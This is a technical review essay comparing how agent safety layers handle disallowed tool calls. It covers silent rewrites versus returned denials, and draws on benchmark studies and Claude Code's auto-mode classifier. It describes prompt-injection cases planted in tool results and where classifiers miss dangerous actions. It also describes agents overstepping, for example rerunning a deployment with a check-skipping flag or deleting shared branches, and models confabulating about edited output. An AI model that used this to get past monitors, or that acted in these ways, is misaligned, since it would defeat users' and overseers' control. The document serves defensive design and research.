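The effect of a notice depends on its wording. zhangzhefang-github's fix used a capitalised reminder that the task was complete. For the invoice, that would be false. It would stop the agent from paying twice, but it would also discourage the agent from dealing with the missing 30. Anthropic advises developers to write such notes as plain facts. Text that reads like a system command can trigger Claude's defences against planted instructions, and Claude then shows the text to the user instead of treating it as context. This notice would avoid both problems: "The safety layer reduced this payment from 70 to 40 because 40 was left in the budget; 30 is still owing."

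Replacing the call makes the agent's history look consistent, but removes what the agent originally proposed. If the agent's plan and the user's request both still mention 70, the history is inconsistent anyway. The agent can then repeat its attempt, as the email agent did.

A result that includes the executed action is useful because it also shows unplanned changes. A payment tool that always returns the amount and recipient would expose a bug in the host as well as a deliberate rewrite. But the receipt only gives the new amount, so a notice has to give the reason. The two work well together if the transcript keeps the call for 70, followed directly by a receipt for 40 and one sentence about the budget. This order also meets the requirements of OpenAI's interface.

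The evidence for preferring one remedy over another is weak. Most of it comes from bug reports and developers' own trials, several of which used models that are now old. The trials added one remedy on top of another instead of testing each separately.

### Whether models notice altered output

Silent rewrites would matter less if models could tell that someone had changed their output. To test this, Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, had models answer 100 simple factual questions. Each time a model wrote "the", the test replaced it with an unrelated word or phrase, such as "canoe", before the model continued. Cetoli ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 open-weight models with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters, and three of those models judged the replies.

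Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, and 1% to 46% remarked on it. Fewer than one reply in a thousand stated that a word had been substituted. Models that commented on the word usually made up an innocent cause. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been trying to be playful, Qwen2.5 72B apologised for a slip, and Qwen2.5 14B attributed the word to a typo in the user's question.

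Cetoli also measured the probability each model assigned to the next few tokens after a substitution. It fell in all 19 models, which Cetoli takes as a sign that the models register the interference without reporting it. But the drop may only show that text is harder to predict after a nonsense word. A payment of 40 instead of 70 would look ordinary, so it should be harder to notice than the word "canoe" in the middle of a sentence.

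In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used more plausible changes. They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven different wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option. Depending on the trial, this text appeared as the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or a complete earlier turn. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

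Claude Opus 4.5 detected altered reasoning in about 35% of trials, but detected an inserted turn, the closest match to a replaced tool call, in only about 9%. It never reported a change in untouched text. In a further 28% of the trials with an inserted turn, it returned to its own preference while still claiming to have written the inserted turn. The email agent similarly returned to its original plan after the edit.

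Detection and reversion had different causes. When the researchers had another model rephrase the inserted reasoning, Claude models detected it much more often but reverted about as often as before. They reverted mainly when the text contradicted their preference. A safety layer that changes one number keeps the agent's style but contradicts its aim. If the pattern carries over to tool calls, the agent would rarely notice the change but often try to undo it.

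Models also detected changes much more often when asked the right question, and with the most helpful prompt, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the altered reasoning. In another test, 14 models had to continue conversations in which the researchers had replaced one of the assistant's turns. The models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so unprompted. Models that were warned beforehand detected more replacements, but they also suspected text that hadn't been changed.

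In long coding runs full of tool calls, the models seemed to rely on superficial clues. Some were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the test software had left in another model's messages. Opus 4.6 disowned almost every coding run, including most of its own successful ones, so a model can seem good at spotting foreign text when it is just distrustful in general.

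Neither study altered a single argument in a tool call, and stronger models have come out since, so agents could detect real rewrites more or less often than these studies found. Even if agents detected most rewrites, it would not be safe to rewrite their calls without telling them, because an agent that notices a change still doesn't know why it was made, or whether it came from its safety layer or from an attacker.

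### What end-of-task scores miss

A developer might test a rewriting layer by checking whether the agent still completes its tasks. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this check can miss. The paper mainly studies a type of guardrail that measures which text influenced an action, and finds that it treats a legitimate transfer as more suspicious when the account number comes from a tool instead of the user. The paper also tests whether a task can pass after an important action in the middle has changed.

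They took recorded runs and picked out protected actions, meaning sensitive actions that the user had authorised, such as sending money. For each one they:

1. froze the transcript just before the action
2. had a model generate the action again
3. executed the new action and compared its immediate effect with the original's
4. replayed the original later calls and the original final answer
5. ran the benchmark's usual check on the completed task

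With three models and 26 decisions each, they had 78 cases, and they repeated each case five times and took the majority result.

| | Passed the final check | Failed the final check |
|---|---|---|
| Protected action preserved | 28 | 0 |
| Protected action changed | 23 | 27 |

The final check therefore missed 23 of the 50 changes, or 46%. In 22 of those 23 cases the model had called the intended tool, so a log that recorded only tool names would not have shown the change either.

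The model, not a safety layer, changed the action in these cases, and step 4 makes a pass more likely because the rest of the run continues as if nothing had happened. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a rewrite would go unnoticed in practice. In 420 live runs, half of them with a guardrail called AttriGuard switched on, the task check and the protected outcome differed only 18 times. In 13 of these, the task passed although the authorised outcome was lost.

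After a silent rewrite, though, the agent continues as if its original call had run, as it does in the replay. If the test for the invoice task checks only that the supplier was paid and that the user got a confirmation, a payment of 40 will pass. A better test would compare the proposed and executed arguments at each step, then compare the agent's final message with the ledger.

Ahad and colleagues also found a fault in AttriGuard that task scores would not have revealed. In the version they tested, an intervention that left only empty tool results could make AttriGuard skip its check of the next batch of calls. This happened to 18 of 168 protected calls. Fifteen of the 18 still did something the user had authorised, and two carried out the unauthorised action. Text that a safety layer adds to the transcript can therefore disrupt the layer's own checks as well as mislead the agent.

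### When a rewrite does no harm

Many rewrites leave the agent with no false belief. For example, Claude Code turns relative file paths into absolute ones before any hook sees them, so that an agent cannot get around a rule about a folder by spelling its path differently. The tool receives a different path from the one the agent wrote, but both refer to the same file, so everything the agent would infer from its own call is still true. Whether those inferences stay true is a reasonable test for any silent rewrite, and the payment of 40 fails it.

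Adding a secret after the agent has written its call also passes. Anthropic lists this among the uses of hooks. The agent requests some data, and the hook inserts the password the service requires. The agent is right about what it requested, and an attacker who hijacks the agent cannot make it reveal a password it has never seen. Replacing a secret with a reference works the same way if the reference always leads back to the same value. Claude Code also uses changed input to deliver the user's answers. When Claude asks a multiple-choice question, a hook can collect the reply and add it to the call in a field that Claude leaves empty.

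Adding a dry-run flag is a good way to make a risky command safe, because the command then shows what it would do without doing it, but the agent may not be able to tell this from the output. With `git clean`, which deletes untracked files, the output of a dry run begins "Would remove", so the agent can tell that the files are still there. However, a dry run of `make`, which builds software, prints the same commands as a real build, so an agent that did not add the flag itself could easily conclude that the build had succeeded.

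Numeric limits are another borderline case. If Claude asks for a shell command to be allowed to run longer than the maximum time, Claude Code reduces the time to the maximum instead of rejecting the call. This is projection, as in the robot experiments. The change doesn't affect a command that finishes within the maximum. If the command runs out of time, the agent needs to know which limit applied, or it may wrongly conclude that the command itself failed.

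Rewriting is also fast. Tallam's decision engine takes a few microseconds per decision, and the changed call can run immediately. A return needs at least one more response from the model, and asking a human can take hours. For an agent that makes thousands of calls a day, returning every relative path for correction would be wasteful. Even when the change matters, a disclosed rewrite keeps most of this speed advantage, because the agent reads the notice with the result at its next step. The remaining drawback is that the layer chooses the substitute, which may be unacceptable even if it provably obeys the rules. For example, a part payment can be within the budget even though neither the user nor the supplier would have agreed to it.

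## Returning the violation so that the agent can revise

If the layer returns the violation instead of choosing a substitute, the agent can revise the action using everything it knows about the task. The result then depends on what the agent proposes next.

### One pass through the loop

For the invoice of 70, the loop has six steps:

1. The agent writes a call to pay 70, and the host holds it back.
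2. The layer looks up the amount already spent, adds 70 and gets 130, so the call fails the check.
3. The host adds a message to the agent's context in place of the tool's result: "Not executed. Total payments may not exceed 100. You have spent 60, so 40 is left."
4. The agent writes a new call, such as a payment of 40.
5. The layer checks the new call against all the rules, using up-to-date figures.
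6. If that call fails too, the host returns another message, and so on until the agent proposes something allowed or runs out of retries.

In step 2, the layer should get its facts from the account system, because the transcript may contain false claims. LeanGuard, the checker built by Sankar and colleagues, takes a fresh snapshot of the database for every call. In one example, a customer wants to exchange an item, and text planted in a tool's output instructs the agent to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card, claiming that the customer has already agreed. LeanGuard doesn't count such text as evidence. It rejects the call because the customer has not confirmed it and the card is not on the account, and tells the agent to ask the customer. The agent can use the customer's confirmation only once, and only for that exact exchange.

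LeanGuard's message in step 3 has two parts. The first lists the rules that failed and the evidence, taken directly from the formal check. The second is a hint in ordinary language, such as a suggestion to ask the customer to confirm. LeanGuard's proofs show that its decisions follow from the written rules, but they do not cover the hint.

Designers also have to decide how long the message stays in the agent's context. In TRIAD, a loop presented in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent sees its rejected plan and the feedback while it revises. Once a revised action runs, only that action and its result enter the permanent history. This keeps the transcript short, but the agent later has no record of the rejection, as with the calls that Agent-C discards, so it may propose the same thing again a few steps later.

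Retrying can also repeat an action that already succeeded. If a payment tool times out, the payment may still have gone through, and an agent used to retrying could pay the invoice again. LeanGuard records each approved call before the tool runs. If the outcome is unknown, it still counts the call as used and rejects a second attempt.

The revision loop needs a limit because, as Schneider pointed out, some rules leave no acceptable next step. TRIAD checks up to three proposals per step, and if the third also fails, it ends the run without executing that proposal.

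### A reason compared with a bare denial

Sankar and colleagues tested whether telling the agent why a call was rejected helps. Five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters each attempted 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench once under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,390 runs per condition. The first condition had no safety layer. In the second, the agent received only a notice that a rejected call had not run. In the third, it also received the rules the call had failed and the hint.

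| | No layer | Bare denial | Rules and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | – | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions recovered | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

A recovery means the agent supplied what was missing, such as the customer's confirmation, and the layer then let the action run. No forbidden call ran with the layer in place, as the design guarantees, whereas agents without it made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database.

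The bare denial lowered task success by a statistically significant 3.8 points (p = 0.007, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the layer had no effect). Task success among agents that received reasons was 1.8 points lower than among agents without a layer (p = 0.21) and 2.0 points higher than among agents that received bare denials (p = 0.13), but neither difference is significant. The rise in the share of denied actions recovered is significant (p = 0.02). Blocked calls fell by 27%, but Sankar and colleagues give no p-value for this.

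So there is reasonable evidence that reasons help agents recover, but it is still unclear whether they help agents finish more tasks. Agents solved about 28 more tasks with reasons than with bare denials, but the number of solved runs that included a recovery rose by only 10, from 25 to 35, which is too few to explain much of the difference. Some of the remaining gain is probably chance, and some may come from agents wasting less effort. After a bare denial, the agent's next attempt at the action repeated the same call and was rejected again 30% of the time, compared with 22% after a reason.

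Recoveries were rare partly because many denials left nothing to recover. The layer's rules produced 1,613 denials across the two conditions:

| What the agent needed to do | Denials |
|---|---|
| Use one of its own tools instead | 534 |
| Change the values in the call | 252 |
| Complete an earlier step first | 298 |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the action had already happened | 191 |
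| Nothing, because the rules forbid the action | 153 |

Most of the first group were telecom agents trying to change settings on the customer's own phone. In the last two groups, giving the agent a reason can at best persuade it to drop the matter.

Four of the five models solved more tasks when denials came with reasons than with bare denials, by 2.2 to 5.8 points. The largest model solved fewer, dropping from 75.9% to 71.2% (p = 0.16). Sankar and colleagues argue convincingly that the reasons did not cause this drop. In 35 of the 43 tasks that the model solved only with bare denials, the agent in the other condition never received a denial. The simulated customers also behave randomly, so two runs of the same task can diverge from the start. But the same randomness affects the four models that improved, and Sankar and colleagues examined only the largest model this closely.

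The layer reduced success mainly in the retail tasks, from 73.9% to 65.3% with bare denials and to 66.0% with reasons. In the airline and telecom tasks, agents that received reasons did slightly better than agents without a layer. One possible cause of the retail drop is a rule that allows each order to be modified only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's own rule and stopped 158 calls.

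LeanGuard's formal rules cover only part of what the company's instructions require, so a separate model judged whether any executed call had broken the full instructions. It flagged 9.7% of runs without the layer, 5.6% when denials gave no reason and 6.5% when they did. The difference between the last two is not significant (p = 0.30). The model also made mistakes, such as marking 18 roaming activations as violations when the customers' phones were in fact abroad.

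Feedback achieved more in a test where the layer looked for ordinary mistakes. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the layer mentioned earlier that alerts a human when its retries run out, with a limit of two retries. Its three checks look for wrong or missing arguments, skipped tools, and pointless calls. Without the layer, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of 580 scenarios. With it, the agent passed 30 of those 151 and failed only 2 of the 429 it had passed before. If these changes were only random variation between runs, the numbers of gains and losses should have been closer.

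Across six models, the layer raised scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points, more than safety instructions in the prompt did for any of them. However, the experiment did not test denying an action without explanation, so it does not show how much the explanation contributed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, ran the checks and judged the results, which may have favoured the layer.

### Repairs that no agent received

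A layer can go further than naming the broken rule and work out a call that would pass. LeanGuard's rules are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and Sankar and colleagues used this to search for repairs. For a rejected call with arguments x, the search looks for new arguments x′ in a short list of candidates such that:

EditOK(x, x′) is true, and the layer allows the call with x′

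EditOK specifies which changes preserve what the user wanted. The search tries up to 32 candidates in order of preference and returns the first one it can prove complies with the rules.

Only the 252 denials caused by the values in the call were suitable for this kind of repair. The search found a provably allowed call for 88 of them, or 35%, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. Most of the repairs were simple, with 64 sending a refund to the original payment method and 18 paying for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. For 47 of the denials, the search had no candidates to try.

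Sankar and colleagues ran the search on logs after the experiment had finished, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent had later made the repaired call by itself, and it solved 16 of those tasks, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests that the repairs were often what the task needed, but the agents that found them may also have been more capable or had easier tasks.

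A repair that the layer executed would be a rewrite with a proof, while one that it offered to the agent would be a return with a suggested call, which MENTOR's prompt shield already provides. Offering the repair seems safer, because whether it suits the user depends on how well someone wrote EditOK. For example, a customer who wanted the refund on a gift card might rather keep the item than have the money go back to an old card, and the agent can ask which they prefer.

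### When no permitted action will do

Telling an agent why its action was blocked helps little if the rules leave no way to finish the task. Sankar and colleagues also tested a version of LeanGuard that gives agents reasons on DTap, a set of simulated workplaces for testing attacks on agents. They allowed the agents to read records but not to change anything.

The layer cut the success rate of attacks in the user's request from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of attacks hidden in tool results from 22.3% to 3.8%. But it also cut the success rate on harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In travel, finance and law, agents with the layer completed none of the harmless tasks. In the medical tasks, the layer didn't let agents register the patient, which accounts for 992 of the 1,918 harmless cases that agents solved only without the layer. Another 810 needed a change that the agent had no permission to make.

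The telecom tasks, which rarely required the agent to change anything, show that this loss came from the permissions. Task success stayed at 75% on them, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A realistic deployment would grant some write permissions, so it would probably stop fewer attacks.

The agents kept trying, and LeanGuard stopped more than 51,000 calls in the harmless tasks, although no revision could have succeeded in most of these tasks. In such cases, the layer should either return a message stating that nothing the agent can do will satisfy the rule or pass the matter to someone who can grant permission.

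In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, the harm was in what the agent wrote to the user, such as a false bill amount. None of these attacks involved a forbidden change, and a layer that checks tool calls cannot catch harm in the agent's messages.

### Letting a repeated call through, or ending the run

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, compared two ways of dealing with an agent that keeps breaking the rules. Both return a warning when they block a call, so the experiment does not compare warnings with silence. The difference is in what happens next:

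- Under block-and-warn, if the agent's next call is exactly the same, the layer treats it as a deliberate override and runs it. Any other forbidden call gets another warning.
- Under soft-block, the layer never lets the call through, and it ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

The agents had to follow written procedures using simple arithmetic tools. A task might require calling one tool to get a list, a second tool on each even number and a third on each odd number, then adding up the results. The rules specified the order of the calls, their arguments and how many there should be. Each run received a compliance score:

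C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules / weight of all the rules)

The table shows the average compliance score and the share of correct final answers, from 360 runs per model in each setting.

| Model | Compliance: no enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct: no enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
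| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. It also reduced the number of correct answers for five of the seven, according to Elkoussy and Perez's figures, although they write that it helps most models on accuracy. The average share of correct answers still rose by two points because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Soft-block ends the run, so the agent cannot recover from a mistake. It reduced the share of correct answers for every model, and the average fell from about 65% to 52%.

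Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94.4% of the answers right while often ignoring the required order of calls. Warnings made it follow the order more closely, but it then got only 71.1% right. The warnings evidently interrupted a way of working that produced correct answers. The loss of accuracy may be acceptable for a rule that prevents harm, but it is a good reason not to enforce procedure for its own sake.

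The agents repeated the identical blocked call after only 3,224 of about 135,000 warnings (2.4%). They did so most often when the warning concerned arguments (4.1%) and least often when it concerned the choice of tool (0.2%). Elkoussy and Perez count the rest, apart from a few unresolved cases, as the agent listening. This definition is generous, because an agent also "listens" if it changes one argument and breaks the same rule again. Gemma-4-26B alone received about 96,000 of the warnings, roughly 270 per run, so it cannot have been correcting its mistakes very well.

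Warnings also made runs longer. Gemma-4-26B used about ten extra calls per run, but its share of correct answers fell slightly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used about six extra calls, and its share of correct answers rose by 23 points.

Block-and-warn would be a poor choice for the company's budget, because the payment would go through if the bill-paying agent repeated its call for 70. The override suits advisory rules, where the agent may know something that the rule's author did not.

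### Revising a plan that contains an attack

TRIAD is meant for agents that have read a planted instruction. A layer that blocks the whole task stops the attack, but the user's legitimate request goes unanswered. Sun and colleagues therefore give the guard, a second language model that inspects each plan, three possible decisions:

- **Proceed:** the action runs.
- **Update:** the action does not run, and the agent revises its plan using the guard's feedback.
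- **Refuse:** the agent has to explain in plain text why it cannot comply, and the run ends without another tool call.

"Refuse" is for requests that are harmful in themselves, and "update" is for legitimate tasks where the plan has gone wrong. The feedback describes what the user wanted, how the agent reasoned, what the proposed action would do, whether it fits the user's goal, and whether earlier tool results contained planted instructions. If the bill-paying agent had read an invoice with a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the guard would point out the instruction and the agent could go back to paying the invoice.

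Sun and colleagues trained a guard called Tri-Guard for these decisions by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on feedback that GPT-5.4 had written about example runs. They compared it in the same loop with TS-Guard, which labels each action either safe or unsafe. The test combined 51 ordinary tasks with 40 planted instructions. An attack counted as successful as soon as the agent used the attacker's tool, even if it later backed out.

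The table shows the results with GPT-5.1, now an older model, as the agent.

| Guard | Attack in request: attack succeeded | Attack in request: task completed | Attack in tool result: attack succeeded | Attack in tool result: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 36.3% | 27.4% | 70.4% |
| TS-Guard | 8.4% | 8.2% | 3.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 6.4% | 36.7% | 6.2% | 48.8% |
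| Tri-Guard | 17.4% | 72.4% | 11.4% | 72.8% |

Agents completed far more tasks with Tri-Guard than with the binary guard, but more attacks succeeded too. When the attack was in the user's request, task completion rose from 8.2% to 72.4% and successful attacks doubled. When the attack was in a tool result, successful attacks more than tripled, and the agent completed only slightly more tasks than it did with no guard. A developer whose agent can send money may well prefer the binary guard.

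The comparison does not show that the update decision caused the difference. The two guards are different models with different training, and they produce different messages. The agent's instructions also differ. After an update, the agent receives an instruction to revise. With guards that lack the three decisions, it receives a message that the severity is unknown and that it can either refuse or revise. The agent may have given up on some tasks because of this wording. A cleaner test would keep Tri-Guard and treat every "update" as a refusal.

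The comparison with the untrained Qwen model is more informative, because that model could also choose among the three decisions. It tended to refuse where Tri-Guard would update, so having the option to update was not enough. Averaged over four agents, training raised task completion from about 26% to 65% for attacks in the request and from 27% to 73% for attacks in tool results. It also raised the rate of successful attacks, from 5.6% to 13.0% for those in the request and from 5.4% to 7.8% for those in tool results.

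TS-Guard comes from ToolSafe, which Mou and colleagues published in 2026. ToolSafe's loop gives the agent a generic hint to try safer tools. In Sun and colleagues' tests of Kimi-2.5 with attacks in tool results, ToolSafe cut successful attacks from 60% to 3%, but task completion fell from 58% to 10%. Putting TS-Guard in TRIAD's loop instead raised completion to 31%. But with Qwen3-32B, the same change lowered completion from 16% to under 1%. The loops also use different formats for tool calls, so the effect of the message is hard to isolate.

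Sankar and colleagues also tested ToolSafe on their customer-service tasks and found nearly the opposite. Task success was 71.6%, close to the 72.7% without a guard, but the share of runs with an executed violation fell only from 2.0% to 1.6%, which could be due to chance. ToolSafe missed most of the violations, as measured by LeanGuard's own rules. Both sets of results come from developers of competing systems.

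A good message also cannot help if the guard doesn't detect the problem. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested a computer-using agent on 45 harmless tasks with hazards hidden in the environment, such as files the agent would overwrite if it took a careless shortcut. Without a guard, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the best guard, it completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely.

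### Agents that cannot or will not use the reason

The argument for returning a violation assumes that the agent can use the reason to improve its plan. The smallest model in Sankar and colleagues' test could not. It recovered 5 actions with bare denials and 5 with reasons, and it repeated rejected calls equally often in both conditions. Adding reasons raised the largest model's recoveries from 3 to 10, but the second-largest model's fell from 9 to 8, so size was not the only factor. *MENTOR* also found that a weak model could use feedback on some sets of tasks but not on others.

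The argument also assumes that the agent is trying to follow the rules. A planted instruction normally remains in the transcript after the violation is returned, so the agent reads it again alongside the reason and may follow it again. A badly motivated agent also learns from the reason where the boundary lies.

### What retries cost

Sun and colleagues measured the delay with Qwen3-32B as the agent. Planning a step took an average of 1.9 seconds without the guard and 7.0 seconds with it, and the slowest step took 27.5 seconds.

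Most of that delay probably came from checking. In a separate count, the guard requested an update in 1,885 of 12,075 rounds, or 16%. One revision settled 93% of these, two settled another 4%, and the rest reached the limit. A case also counted as settled if a revision led to a refusal. If revisions were equally common in the timing test, they would account for only about one of the five extra seconds. The guard model would spend the other four checking each plan, which it would have to do even if the layer only blocked actions. A layer with precise rules avoids much of this delay because it does not wait for a second model.

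Retries also lengthen the transcript. In the DTap travel tasks, 2 runs ended without a score when there was no layer, and 63 did when LeanGuard returned reasons. In customer service, the number rose from 228 to 319. Most of these conversations had become too long for the model, probably in part because of the rejected calls and the messages about them. Sankar and colleagues excluded unscored runs from their success rates, so the rates omit some of the runs that retries may have harmed most.

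If the check is a guess, every retry is also another chance for it to be wrong. Suppose a guard misses a forbidden action with probability m, and an agent proposes n different forbidden actions in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With m = 5% and three attempts, this is about 14%. The real risk is usually lower, because many agents change course after the first rejection and a guard tends to judge similar actions the same way. By contrast, a rule that compares a payment with the remaining budget rejects the hundredth payment of 70 as reliably as the first.

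## How coding agents handle a denied action

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor all return denied actions to the agent. They run on developers' own machines, where a wrong command can delete work. In each, a second language model reviews risky actions. That model can misjudge an action, so the vendor has to decide how many harmless actions to block in order to catch the dangerous ones. All three vendors adopted this design because the older response, asking a human, was working badly.

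### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that they paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. This is known as approval fatigue. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

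Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them but only 3% of permission prompts. This comparison is also weak evidence of carelessness, because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety.

The better evidence is that users turned the approval prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that a sizeable minority of Codex users had approved every command beginning with `python` in advance, which lets the agent run any program it can write.

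### Which actions Claude Code checks

Auto mode replaces the human approver with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the design in March 2026. Most actions never reach the classifier:

1. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow, forbid or require a prompt for particular commands.
2. It then allows actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder, with a few exceptions such as protected files. The user can review those edits later through version control.
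3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one for all `python` commands. Narrow rules stay in force, so a command like `npm test` can run without review. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still let through a destructive argument its author did not foresee. A setting addresses this by sending nearly all shell commands to the classifier, but the agent then has to wait for each check.

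Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager actions, where the agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user authorised. In one case from its incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete them from the shared server. In another, a safety check stopped a deployment, and the agent reran the command with a flag that skips the check.

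### Two stages and their error rates

The classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to err on the side of blocking and produces a single token, yes or no. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same text but reasons before it decides. Only the final instruction differs between the two prompts, so the server can reuse most of its work from the first stage.

| Test set | Cases | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
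|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If all 10,000 real calls were harmless, the first stage would wrongly flag 850 of them and the second would clear all but 40. The second stage also clears some dangerous actions that the first had flagged, so the two stages together miss more dangerous actions than the first stage alone.

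The 17% is about 9 of 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but accepted something that looked like the user's approval without checking whether it covered that action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to a force push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

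### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because an agent can write a persuasive but wrong justification, such as a claim that the user approved the action earlier. It also removes tool results, where planted instructions usually enter. For example, a file might tell the agent to send the project's `.env` file, which often holds passwords, to an outside address. The classifier never receives that instruction, but it can block the agent's command because the command would send secrets to that address.

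Anthropic tested two alternatives. The classifier did worse on the overeager actions when it could also read the explanations and tool results. When it could read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

Because of this restriction, the classifier has no record of where a value came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

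According to Anthropic, a user can clear many blocks by sending a message that names both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch to be overwritten. "You can force-push" is not enough. If the agent asks in its own text whether it may force-push to a certain branch, a reply of "yes" may not count as approval either, because the classifier receives the user's answer without the agent's question.

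Claude Code's classifier now also reads the project's standing instructions to Claude. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code itself runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether there are any, so the classifier does not have to rely on the agent's account.

When one agent gives a task to another, the task appears in the second agent's transcript as a user message, so everything in it looks authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the handover, while the transcript still shows that the task came from the first agent. It also reviews the second agent's work at the end. If it finds a problem, the first agent still gets the second agent's report, but with a security warning at the top.

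### After a denial

When a call is blocked, Claude receives a tool result telling it to respect the boundary, look for a safer way to do the task and not try to work around the block. The instruction is needed because an agent trying to finish a task may treat a refusal as something to get around, much as one agent skipped a deployment check that had failed.

The reason given with a denial is short, and in most sessions it only names the matching rule, such as "[Data Exfiltration]". The agent can tell from this what kind of danger the classifier detected, but not which part of the command to change. LeanGuard, by contrast, returns the failed rules, evidence and a hint.

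For some rules, the fix is obvious. The classifier blocks a forced deletion such as `rm -rf "$VAR"` if the variable's value isn't visible to it. Claude can clear the block by writing out the actual path, which shows what would be deleted.

The wording of a denial can also mislead the agent about its user. Denials in Claude Code used to read as if the user did not want to proceed, but after a July change listed in Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.208* (2026), they read that permission was denied. Under the old wording, an agent stopped by an automatic check could have concluded that its user had changed their mind.

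Claude Code's auto mode pauses after 3 blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Some rules can't be overridden by approval. By default, sending data outside is a hard denial, and a user who still wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

In March 2026, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit, because there was nobody to ask. Anthropic has since changed this so that Claude keeps working, though the blocked action still does not run. This prevents a few wrong blocks from ending a long overnight job. It also removes much of the limit's purpose, because Anthropic had called it a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want, and such an agent can now keep trying for as long as nobody is watching.

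Anthropic lists two later changes that also favour keeping the agent running. Since October, the desktop app and the VS Code editor have denied certain dangerous deletions immediately instead of stopping to ask the user, even in the mode that skips nearly all prompts. They also give the agent a hint on how to rewrite the command. In November, Anthropic added a setting that denies any call that would otherwise wait for approval.

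If the classifier fails to give a verdict, for example because a server times out, Claude Code normally denies the action or asks the user, whereas the airline checks let actions through when they crashed.

### Why wrong blocks are survivable

Anthropic argues that returning the denial is what makes false positives, or wrongly blocked actions, survivable. A rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but a long session contains many checked calls. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in 200 such calls is

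1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

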